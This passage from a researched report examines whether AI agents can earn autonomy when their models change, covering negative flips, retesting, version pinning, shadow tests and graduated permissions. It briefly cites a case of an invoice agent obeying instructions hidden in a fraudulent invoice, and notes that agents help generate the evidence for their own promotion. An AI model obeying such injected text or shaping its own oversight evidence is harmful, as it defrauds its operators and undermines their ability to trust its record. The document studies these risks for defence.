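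The Profile is the best of the four as a basis for a working policy because it is the only one that gives definite guidance on permissions and new settings as well as models. It would be stronger if it adopted the step-by-step approach for partial retests. Sato's scores could help operators decide when to widen an agent's permissions, provided they reset the scores or lower them sharply whenever the model changes.

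### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that retesting takes too much work. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that at most 1 of the coding agent's pull requests in 100 has a serious fault. That takes 300 clean runs. If checking each one takes ten minutes, a retest takes 50 hours, and monthly renewal takes 600 hours a year, not counting retests after model updates. Hsu and colleagues reply that companies should match the level of assurance to the risk, that most agents could stay at Level 1, which involves no testing, and that agents on a shared platform could inherit its controls. These measures would reduce the work of documenting agents much more than the work of measuring how often they fail.

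Another objection is that the triggers are vague and that the company with most to gain from continuity applies them. A manager who wants to keep an agent running has a reason to call an edit immaterial. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors will lean towards favorable classifications. Their countermeasures include recording the source of each piece of evidence and treating claims without evidence as unprofiled, and they propose pilots to test whether these are sufficient. They would also ask different reviewers to classify the same agents, to see how much the categories depend on who applies them. The reviewers should classify changes too, since two reviewers could agree on an agent's tier and still disagree about whether a new prompt voids its Profile.

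Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule avoids most of that discretion for models and prompts, but it requires agents to stop work. A company whose agents all run on one provider's model could have to suspend all of them on the same day. The company can limit the disruption by pinning the old version while it validates the new one, but only while the provider keeps the old version available.

The most serious objection to these proposals is that no field evidence yet shows that agents requalified under any of them fail less often than agents whose owners ran a few checks and carried on. Research elsewhere does little to fill the gap. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agentic systems by their main concern and found 105 on agents' behavior but only 14 on whether a validation result stays valid over time. The count measures the amount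 of research, not its quality, and a single reviewer screened the papers, but it suggests that the proposals' sample sizes and expiry dates rest mostly on judgment.

Hsu and colleagues respond with a staged program in which institutions would first agree on vocabulary, then produce Profiles from documents, and only then test real deployments. They would count the testing stage a success if it surprised the institutions, for example by finding permissions broader than the written policy. Such findings would show that Profiles expose errors in paperwork. To learn whether the invalidation rules work, the institutions would also need to retest some agents after changes the rules classed as harmless and count how often performance had dropped.

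### Certification on a schedule

Established certification mostly covers organizations. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, accredited outsiders can certify that a company has a sound management system. As Hsu and colleagues point out, the certificate does not cover how any particular agent behaves, so it can remain valid through any number of model changes without giving customers any information about them. In their proposed Level 3, an outside assessor would test the agent itself, but they have not yet settled who would qualify as an assessor, how to prevent conflicts of interest, or whether a registry should check samples of the results.

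AIUC-1, a commercial AI agent standard launched in 2025, already requires certified companies to repeat technical testing at least every three months, and its certificates last a year. Like a Profile's expiry date, a fixed schedule can catch a silent update, but it may do so late. The three faults in Claude Code began and ended within 47 days, and quarterly tests at the beginning of March and June would have missed all of them. A company that relies on such a certificate should therefore ask the vendor which model version the testers used and whether the agent still runs on it.

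## Which changes cancel a record and which leave it standing

A customer who learns that a vendor has changed its agent since the last test must decide how much the change matters. The vendor may have changed the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), the serving software, a prompt or setting, or the agent's tools and permissions. The agent's memory may also have grown, or its users or surroundings may have changed while the agent itself stayed the same.

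### Six types of change under different rules

The US nuclear rule applies the same eight questions to every modification, the EU's railway regulation applies the same six criteria, and Waymo's reviewers use the same twelve criteria for every release. Other rules and proposals distinguish more between types of change. If one of them does not mention a type, the table gives its closest provision.

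| Change | Aviation software rules | FDA rules | EU Code of Practice | Hsu and colleagues | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Design change; probably a retest of the whole network | No review if an authorized plan covers the change and it passes the agreed tests | New full assessment if further training undermines the safety case | Profile suspended until retest | Agent suspended until full validation |
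| Serving software | Impact analysis for a new processor or compiler | Usually no new clearance for a security update that affects nothing else | New full assessment if extra computing power at run time undermines the safety case | Profile covers one hosting environment | No stated rule; drift monitor may react |
| Prompts and settings | Impact analysis for data that turns functions on or off | New clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it | New full assessment if a new way of building the model into products undermines the safety case | Void if the edit can alter tested behavior | Full validation for prompts |
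| Tools and permissions | Impact analysis, including the safety assessment of the function | Intended use must stay the same | New full assessment if access to more tools undermines the safety case | Void for new access or more consequential actions | Higher risk score; no stated retest |
| Memory | European guidance excludes models that learn in service | Plans can cover continued learning, within limits | No specific provision | Void if a scaffold change can alter tested behavior | No stated rule; drift monitor may react |
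| Users and environment | Service history counts only as far as the old environment matches the new | New scanners or patient subgroups if a plan lists them | Number of users can trigger lighter tests | Void for a new operational design domain | No stated trigger; drift monitor may react |

Changes to an agent's memory are the least well covered. An agent that keeps notes between tasks changes slightly after every task, so a rule triggered by every change is unworkable. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) comes closest to a usable rule. It proposes rerunning a fixed set of regression tests after a change of model version, prompt template or document-ranking method, or after a major update to the documents the system draws on. An agent's memory is a document collection that the agent writes itself, so a company could rerun the tests after, say, every thousand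 new entries.

Most of the rules require more work when a failure would be more serious or the change is more novel. Aviation's verification objectives are strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The nuclear rule covers malfunctions with results the safety report does not address, and consequence and novelty come first among the railway criteria. Hsu and colleagues void a Profile when an agent gets more consequential powers or a new domain. This is sensible because a record contains little evidence about situations the agent never faced while earning it. The exception is Narayanan and Nagaraj, who suspend an agent for any new model but not necessarily for a dangerous new tool, perhaps because software can easily check a version name or a prompt's fingerprint.

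The rules differ more on who classifies a change. American aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators normally classify their own changes first, and the NRC may not hear of a change for up to two years. Under the railway software standard, an independent assessor evaluates the classification at all but the lowest integrity level. The FDA agrees on the tests before the manufacturer builds the new version. Waymo and the AI developers mostly judge their own changes, and a bank would judge changes to its own agents. At both Boeing and Shearon Harris, the company that wanted the change underestimated what the change could affect. An independent check on the classification would probably help more than a finer set of categories.

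These frameworks also differ on whether small changes add up. Under the railway rules, this is an explicit consideration, while the FDA's plans and the EU Code can allow each version to be slightly worse than the last. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor limits the total decline.

### Tracing effects in code and in neural networks

Change impact analysis assumes that engineers can find everything a change affects. This is often possible in modular code. Suppose an accounting program has a function that converts currencies, and only the invoice and expenses modules call it. A change to that function can affect those modules and whatever uses their results. If the payroll module shares no data with any of them, it will run the same instructions on the same inputs as before, so the old payroll tests still count. Engineers strengthen this separation by limiting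 which parts of a program can write to the same memory or use the same processor time.

The boundary is only as good as the engineers' list of connections, which was incomplete for Boeing's angle-of-attack sensor and Waymo's school-bus feature.

In a neural network, there is usually no such boundary to find. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If further training changes the weights by ΔW, the result changes from Wx to

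(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The extra term is zero only for inputs that ΔW maps to zero. An update meant to improve how a model reads German invoices will therefore usually change its calculation for English ones too.

Most of these changes may be tiny, but even a tiny one can alter the answer. When a language model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, as in the prompts used to detect silent updates, a slight shift can change which one it picks, and every later token depends on that pick. For an agent, a different token can mean a different file or account number. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where a slight shift can turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the margin between them is small.

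Training aimed at one ability can damage others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven coding models with their fine-tuned versions on three benchmarks. Across 7,539 examples, the pass rate fell from 52.4% to 43.1% after fine-tuning. Nearly half of the regressions were format or parsing errors, often because the fine-tuned model added markup of the kind coding agents use. Two of the fine-tuned models had improved by more than 13% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug-fixing tasks.

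The scaffold is ordinary code, so engineers can trace a change through it, but only as far as the text it sends to the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tested releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with a fixed model. One release rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented tool results. The agent then made 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3 and used 52% more tokens, while solving the same share of tasks. Both changes had passed all the project's automated tests. Across releases, changes to context handling and to the layer that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse performance, while changes to security and extension features were less risky.

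This suggests a rough way to sort changes to the invoice agent:

- A check between the agent and the bank that blocks any payment above the order value leaves the record almost intact, because the model never sees the check.
- If the instructions and the invoices stay the same, letting the agent pay larger sums without approval cancels only the record of harm that depended on staff catching mistakes.
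- A new tool, even a read-only one, usually adds a description to the text the model reads on every task. It can therefore affect tasks that do not need the tool.
- New weights put the whole failure probability in doubt until the company tests the new version.

A claim that the new version is no worse than the old one may deserve more confidence after a small prompt edit than after a change of weights. That confidence should come from tests of similar edits, because tracing the code cannot provide it.

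### Negative flips

Because researchers cannot trace what an update does to a model, they run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results. A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an old model solves 800 of 1,000 tasks, and its replacement fixes 30 of the failures but breaks 20 of the successes. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, but the negative flip rate is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%.

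Breaks matter more than fixes for earned autonomy. Companies stop checking the kinds of task that an agent already does well, so breaks tend to happen in unchecked work and fixes in work that staff still check.

The observation is older than language models. *RAGFlip* (2026), which applies the same measure to replacing an agent's document search, cites a 2012 paper on search engines in which average rankings improved while results for some individual queries got worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, credit 2021 work on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, which Xie and colleagues extended to language processing the same year.

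Sheng and Lu measured flips in five updates to small open models. These are their results for the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's model family:

| Test | Correct before | Broken by the update | Negative flip rate | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | +2.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 147 | 61 | 41.5% | +4.5 |
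| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | +3.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% | +7.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 125 | 15 | 12.0% | +1.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 296 | 40 | 13.5% | +2.8 |

The average score rose on every test. On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3 gained 2.1 points overall. It corrected about 428 of the old model's wrong answers but missed 365 questions the old model had answered correctly. Changes between right and wrong answers were rarest on school mathematics, where the old model already solved about nine problems in ten. Even if an update made the invoice agent fail on only 2.6% of the 3,000 invoices it had handled correctly, the company would have 78 wrong payments.

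Some of these flips are luck, because the first two tests are multiple choice and a model that guesses right before an update may guess wrong afterwards. Sheng and Lu also ran each version only once per question. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and counted a change only if it was larger than measurement error would explain. From Llama 3 to 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably deteriorated. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% reliably improved and 12.7% reliably deteriorated.

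Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that chance alone could produce as many deteriorations as the Qwen update had, but not as many as the Llama update had. For the Llama update, he compared the repeated runs with a single run of each version. The single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they flagged were not reliable. He calculates that three runs per question would be enough for a good measurement.

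The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen3 at law, while both improved in the other three subjects. A company that keeps separate records for domestic, foreign-currency and handwritten invoices could notice such a loss, but it would miss it if it tracked only a single success rate.

### Updates to larger agents

Studies of larger commercial agents mostly report averages, which can still reveal regressions. *AgentSPEX* (2026) tested three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, before and after a move from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Mini-SWE-agent's score fell from 76.8% to 75.6%, which could easily be chance, but Live-SWE-agent's fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. Evidence that a new model matches the old one in one scaffold may therefore not apply in another.

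*TensorBench* (2026) measured how often coding agents broke a project's existing tests while making a change. Across three successive versions of OpenAI's Codex, the share of patches that broke existing tests went from 28.1% to 36.7% and then to 23.6%, although the pass rate rose each time. A company that upgraded to the middle version because of its pass rate would have got an agent more likely to break working code.

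In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents often failed some attempts at tasks they could solve. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Many models were also sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning of the instructions the same, which is another reason to retest after a prompt edit.

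Variation between runs makes it harder to compare versions. In the Qwen Code study, the share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39% across 35 releases, but two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks. At that rate of disagreement, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 10 points, so much of the 16-point range may not reflect real differences between releases.

An update can also change the model that scores an agent's work. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model that judged whether search results were relevant. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human judges from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Under the first prompt, at least a third of the old model's correct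 judgments must have become wrong. A company that uses a model to check its agent should therefore avoid updating both at once, or it won't know which update changed the scores.

### Reducing flips

Developers can train a new model to keep its predecessor's correct answers. The main method is distillation, which penalizes the new model during training for departing from the old one's predictions. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues aimed to improve the model while keeping the negative flip rate below a set limit, and approximated this with a distillation term. Other methods combine several models, average the old and new weights, or add a small trained component called an adapter. According to Cacioli, one such adapter reduced flips by up to 40%. A 40% reduction would leave about 219 of Qwen3's 365 broken answers.

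A model distilled to stay close to its predecessor has less room to improve and may copy its mistakes. Distillation also requires control over training, which the invoice company doesn't have.

An operator that runs both versions can instead send risky tasks to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of the tasks. Choosing them at random would catch about 10% of flips, while the better of two warning signals caught between 29% and 40% in three examples. Only one example gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because sending a task back also gives up any improvement on it. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator should expect less. No signal worked best for every task or update, so the operator would also have to test the warning system after each update.

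### Update opacity

Staff who work with an agent learn where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge misleading. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases in which even expert users cannot explain why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. They call this update opacity. It differs from the usual difficulty of explaining AI systems, because a user could have a good explanation of the current version's answer and still not know why the previous version answered differently.

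Suppose the old model makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 invoices, nine of them on handwritten ones. Staff check every handwritten invoice, so only one wrong payment gets through. The new model makes eight mistakes, but only two are on handwritten invoices. As with the coding agent's reviewers, if staff still check only handwritten invoices, more errors get through (six wrong payments) even though the new model makes fewer mistakes.

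Ferrario and Hatherley write that users may not know what changed in a system because the company never recorded it, or because the information is out of their reach, too technical, or too long to read during the working day. Telling users about every change would overload them, so they propose measuring several aspects of the system and informing users only when a change passes a set threshold. They point out that the EU AI Act does not solve the problem, because a change can be too small to require a new assessment and still alter how far users should rely on the system.

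Thresholds are hard to set. A threshold on average performance would miss the change in the invoice example, since the average improved. A threshold on negative flips, the cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, would be better. A short notice that the new model now fails on a certain kind of invoice would let staff know what to check.

### Old failures may also stop being relevant

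A company normally adds a rule or a check after an agent makes a serious mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested whether such fixes were still needed in a repository that he and several AI agents used for job applications, language study and personal administration. He recreated the circumstances of five past failures in isolated copies of the repository, with and without the fix, and ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times in each condition.

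The agent completed four of the five tasks. Three of the four failures did not recur, even without the fix. In one of those three, an agent had quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed, but Sonnet 5.5 read the latest entry first in all six runs. The fourth failure, in which counts went out of date when someone added a new skill (a file of instructions for one kind of task), recurred in all three runs without the automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

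Three clean runs are weak evidence that the failures had disappeared, because they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. The original failures also happened on other models, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cannot attribute the difference to a newer version. In two of the three cases, the test did not show whether the fix was still necessary. In one of them, the agent never attempted the destructive command that the fix was meant to block.

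The study still supports treating old failures as evidence that can go out of date. A replay with enough runs could justify dropping one of the old model's mistakes from the invoice agent's record, and it need not be expensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took ten minutes and would have cost about $3.55 at standard prices. He recommends recording which model version led to each rule and setting a date to retest the rule.

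Failures caused by the environment may outlast failures in a model's own behavior. Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures in the study, though a single day of audits found 35 of them. The problem kept returning in new forms after each new check because the files kept changing, regardless of which model read them.

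## Whether models change too fast for agents to earn autonomy

When the model changes, the invoice company needs new evidence before its staff can stop checking payments. If each new model arrives before the company has collected that evidence, staff never stop checking. Whether an agent can earn autonomy therefore depends on how long each version lasts compared with how long it takes to test.

### How often developers release and retire models

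Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of language model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Some of these changes were trivial, because Epoch AI counts any model with a higher score as the new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

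A company doesn't need to switch models whenever the lead changes, especially when another developer takes it. New models come slightly less often for a company that stays with one developer. By Epoch AI's dates, Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and May 2026, 42 to 111 days apart. OpenAI's general-purpose models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came 28 to 98 days apart.

A company that pins its model has to change only when the developer retires it. This table combines Epoch AI's release dates with the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's documentation:

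| Model | Released | Notice given | Retirement | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | November 2026 | January 2027 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | October 2026 | April 2027 | 17 |

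The length of notice matters because it may be all the time a customer has to test a replacement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, down from six months in about 2024, according to current and older copies of its *Model Deprecations* page. OpenAI promises six months for general models and three for specialized ones, but it can retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. Its list shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Companies that rent a model through another platform may get less. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, gives 14 days' notice, although it may adjust this to match the schedules of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

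### How long the evidence takes

If the invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day, it needs 75 days to complete 3,000 runs without a failure, enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. In seven weeks it completes 1,960 such runs, which supports a limit of about 1 in 650. A company that adopted every new leader on Epoch AI's index would typically switch models before the agent reached 3,000. At 1,000 invoices a day, the agent would need three days.

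| Invoices a day | Days to support 1 in 1,000, no failures | The same with one failure | Limit after seven weeks, no failures | The same with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 119 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 410 |
| 200 | 15 | 24 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One wrong payment raises the number of runs needed from about 3,000 to about 4,750. Even an agent that fails on one in 10,000 invoices, a tenth of the failure rate the company allows, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in its first 3,000. If the company then changes the agent to prevent a repeat, it also has to decide how much of the record to keep.

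People may react to a failure more strongly than the statistics justify. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. In *Earned Autonomy*, the newsletter writer kenschachter suggests a milder response, which is to check the agent more closely for a while after a mistake without disregarding months of reliable work. That seems about right for a payment error if the company can recover the money, but too lenient otherwise.

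A high volume of work shortens the wait for evidence but doesn't reduce the labor of checking, since a run counts only if someone checks it. At two minutes an invoice, 3,000 checks take 100 hours. Repeating them every seven weeks would take about 745 hours a year.

### Pinning a version

Pinning a model version is the simplest way to make its track record last. If the company had adopted Claude Opus 4.5 at launch, it would have had the model for 424 days. It could have spent the first 75 days collecting evidence and used the resulting permission for almost a year.

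During that year the company would have missed the improvements in newer models and still faced faults in the serving software and its own scaffold. It would also have had a bigger change to make at the end, because Anthropic recommends that users of Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, skipping Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

Some companies can keep a model beyond its official retirement. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for this purpose, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it indefinitely. Companies that do this give up some capability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scored about 153 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro, which led the index, scored about 161.

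The company's own changes can interrupt a record too. At micro1, the first two behavior-relevant deployments in the period that Zhang and Esposito studied were 95 days apart, but the third came 13 days after the second. An agent doing 40 tasks a day would complete 3,800 in the first interval and 520 in the second. Pinning the model therefore gains a company little if it rewrites its prompts every two weeks.

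### Running both versions on the same tasks

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. Doing this on stored work avoids the 75-day wait and can reduce checking, because staff need to review only the cases where the versions disagree.

Suppose the company has 3,000 invoices that the old version processed after staff stopped checking. It runs the new version on them with payment switched off, and software compares the results. The new version can be wrong in two ways. It can produce the same wrong payment as the old version, or it can be wrong where the two differ. The old version's record limits the chance of a shared error to 1 in 1,000. If staff examine every difference and never find the new version at fault, the chance of the other kind of error is also at most 1 in 1,000. Therefore

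P(new version wrong) ≤ 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/500

Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90% confident in the total. If the versions disagree on 3% of invoices, staff check 90 cases. Testing the new version alone would take about 1,150 checked invoices to support the same claim with the same confidence. The smaller number of checks is enough only if the old record still applies to these invoices, so a silent update or a change in the invoice mix would undermine the result for the new version as well.

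The company must also have saved what the old version received. *The Agent Backfill Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) says teams often discover weeks into a replay that the agent gathered its inputs on request from systems that have since changed. For example, a supplier may have changed its bank details, so the new version could give a different answer and still be correct. The article recommends storing the model version, prompt version, tool definitions and a fingerprint of the retrieved information with every action.

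Companies may also have to store their tests independently of the developer. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and grading tools to shut down on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move to another product.

A replay is harder to interpret if the company changes other things at the same time as the model. Sometimes the upgrade forces it to. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the standard temperature setting, which controls randomness, so a company that had adjusted it has to drop the adjustment when it upgrades. In other cases the company chooses to combine changes. According to Zhang and Esposito, micro1's April deployment combined a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large prompt rewrite. Testing the new prompt on the old model first would isolate the effect of the prompt.

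*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows how a side-by-side test can look more precise than it is. It compared two versions of a coding agent's retrieval system on 370 paired tasks and found that the average reward rose by 0.0349. The first interval around this result was too narrow because it treated the tasks as independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories. With about eight tasks per repository and a modest correlation of 0.2 between tasks within a repository, 370 tasks would carry about as much information as 154 independent ones.

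### Running the new version without authority

In a shadow test, the new version processes live work but cannot act, while the old version keeps doing the job. Both versions get the same current data, so the company doesn't have to reconstruct anything, but it pays for two models and has to wait for real invoices to arrive.

At 40 invoices a day, Anthropic's 60 days' notice allows 2,400 shadow runs, enough to support a failure rate of about 1 in 800 if none fails. Two weeks allows 560, enough for about 1 in 190. A company with low volume should therefore start shadow runs before the developer announces a retirement. This is often possible. For example, Opus 5.5 had been available for two months when Anthropic announced the end of Opus 4.5. If the company starts 75 days before the retirement date, it can move its permission to the new version without a gap.

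Shadow testing suits the invoice agent because each invoice leads to one payment that staff can inspect. It is much less informative for an agent whose actions affect what happens next. If the shadow version drafts an email asking a supplier for a missing document, nobody sends it, so no reply arrives and the test ends. The company can continue the test with a simulated supplier, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

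### Smaller claims and permissions by type of action

A company can also require less evidence by limiting the harm a failure could do. The agent needs 300 clean runs to support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100, which takes about a week and a half at 40 invoices a day if staff check only on working days. If each failure could lose the full payment, a $200 payment limit would keep the expected loss at or below $2 per invoice. The company could raise the limit to $800 after 1,200 clean runs, which support a failure probability of at most 1 in 400, and to $2,000 after 3,000 clean runs, without increasing the maximum expected loss.

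This lets the agent recover some autonomy soon after an upgrade, while people continue to approve larger payments. It works only if the payment limit caps the loss, which it would not do if the agent sent a supplier's bank details to the wrong person.

Other permissions need hardly any record. The newsletter writer shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, sorts actions by how hard they are to undo. An agent can read freely and take reversible actions that are logged, while people monitor actions that are hard to undo and approve irreversible ones. The organization caps the agent's autonomy for each type of action, and the agent's record determines its autonomy up to that cap. Permission to read files can survive a model upgrade more easily than permission to delete them, because it is justified mainly by how little harm a mistake would do. Reading is still risky if the files are confidential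 and the agent can also send messages.

Kenschachter proposes keeping a separate count of successes and failures for each category of task, so that an agent's record for posting status updates doesn't affect its permission to draft emails to publishers. Separate counts take longer to build up. If the invoice agent's 40 daily tasks fell evenly into four categories, each category would need 300 days to reach 3,000 runs. Grouping similar categories would shorten the wait but would require assuming that the agent is about equally reliable at them.

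### What happens to permissions after an upgrade in practice

Few published accounts describe companies resetting an agent's permissions after a model upgrade. The closest example is Shyanming's second-hand description of a database-operations platform that ties each stability certificate to a specific pair of model and playbook (a set of operating steps). When the model changes, the platform reruns the certification tests and lists any regressions before the new pair goes into use.

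Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a more detailed system in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Every new agent starts with permission only to read and list information, whatever its test results. It can rise through three further tiers, the highest of which gives it full access, with people reviewing its actions afterwards. The tier depends on a weighted score covering accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over the agent's last 50 actions. A low safety score leads to immediate demotion, however good the other scores are.

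Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions must pass tests before release, and one unauthorized tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. AWS says a model update can make an accurate agent unreliable overnight, but it gives no rule for returning an upgraded agent to the lowest tier.

The short window partly makes up for this, since an agent doing 40 tasks a day replaces its whole record in little more than a day. The window can catch a new model that fails often, but not one that fails once in 100 tasks, because 50 clean actions support a failure probability of at most about 1 in 17. AWS also restores the last stable version when safety drops, which is a good safeguard as long as the developer still serves the model that version used.

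Companies also need to deal with actions that the old version started. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when the agent's limit falls. Each approval carries a number identifying the permissions in force when it was issued. The software that executes orders rejects any approval with an outdated number, and the agent must apply again. A company that changed its invoice agent's model could use the same mechanism to stop payments approved under the old permissions. Shajari tested the mechanism only on simulated trading.

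### The case that earned autonomy is unworkable

Critics have supplied the main parts of the argument that models change too fast for agents to earn autonomy, although some of them would reject that conclusion. If a company has few tasks and upgrades often, each version can be replaced before it has completed enough tasks to earn autonomy. The company also can't assume that results from earlier versions still hold. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of open chat models, concludes that nobody should presume a trust score carries over to later generations without measuring again. It recommends a new audit after any change to a model's weights, chat template or instruction training.

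High stakes make the wait longer. An agent that approves two large bank transfers a day would need more than four years to complete 3,000, and by then its developer would probably have replaced the model three times. The Profit Elevator's *The Agent Trilemma*, crediting a researcher named Narayanan, argues more generally that a use of agents can have only two of three properties at once, which are being general-purpose, high-stakes and automated.

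*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that competence at ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist an attack, however much time it has had to prove itself. The invoice agent could pay 3,000 honest suppliers correctly and still obey instructions that a fraudster had hidden in the next invoice. Agents also help produce the evidence for their own promotion, since the tests and logs often come from the same session that would gain the extra authority.

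Zhang and Zhang would still let agents earn autonomy, but only within a maximum set of effects fixed when the user first grants permission. The agent's performance would determine how much of that set it can use, and only a new grant from the user could raise the maximum. The grant would also list the changes under which it stays valid, so a switch to an unapproved kind of model would suspend it even if the agent's possible actions stayed the same. The proposal is a formal model, and they have not measured how often agents' permissions become outdated or how much work the suspensions would cause.

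### The case that it is workable

Supporters can accept most of these points. Shyanming agrees that carrying the whole record over is wrong, because the company measured its scaffold with a particular model in it. But resetting everything would waste months of evidence and make upgrades practically impossible. Shyanming proposes suspending the old evidence until the new model passes certification, and thinks this would take little effort because the company already has recorded cases to rerun and compare.

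This is the strongest argument for workability because it separates the work of building a test from the work of repeating it. The invoice company spent 75 days collecting its cases but could rerun them in an afternoon. Shyanming suggests rerunning the record's "greatest hits". Memorable cases can reveal regressions, but they aren't a random sample of future work, so they can't support a limit on the failure probability. A company would do better to rerun every stored case, or a random selection, and add the memorable ones as a separate test.

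Shajari also thinks permissions need not start again from zero. In the proposed system, a change triggers reassessment of only the evidence that depends on what changed, and permissions can grow again once new evidence supports them. Limiting reassessment this way saves much less work for a new model than for a new tool.

### How volume and stakes decide it

Several papers take an intermediate position. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* calls a full rerun after every release costly and often unnecessary. It proposes matching the effort to how sensitive a claim is to the model and how much depends on the claim. For sensitive claims, it recommends choosing a small "sentinel" test in advance and running it on each new version. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work and adjusting permissions to the risk in areas such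 as healthcare. *The AI Evaluability Gap* proposes recertifying systems at different rates and warns that evidence often loses its value in sudden jumps.

This position fits the arithmetic best. Suppose a company pins each model for 14 months and spends a quarter of that time collecting evidence. It needs about 28 checked tasks a day to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 283 a day for 1 in 10,000. Many customer-service and invoice agents do enough work for the first target, and some for the second. An agent that makes two large transfers a day does far too few for either, so people should keep approving its transfers.
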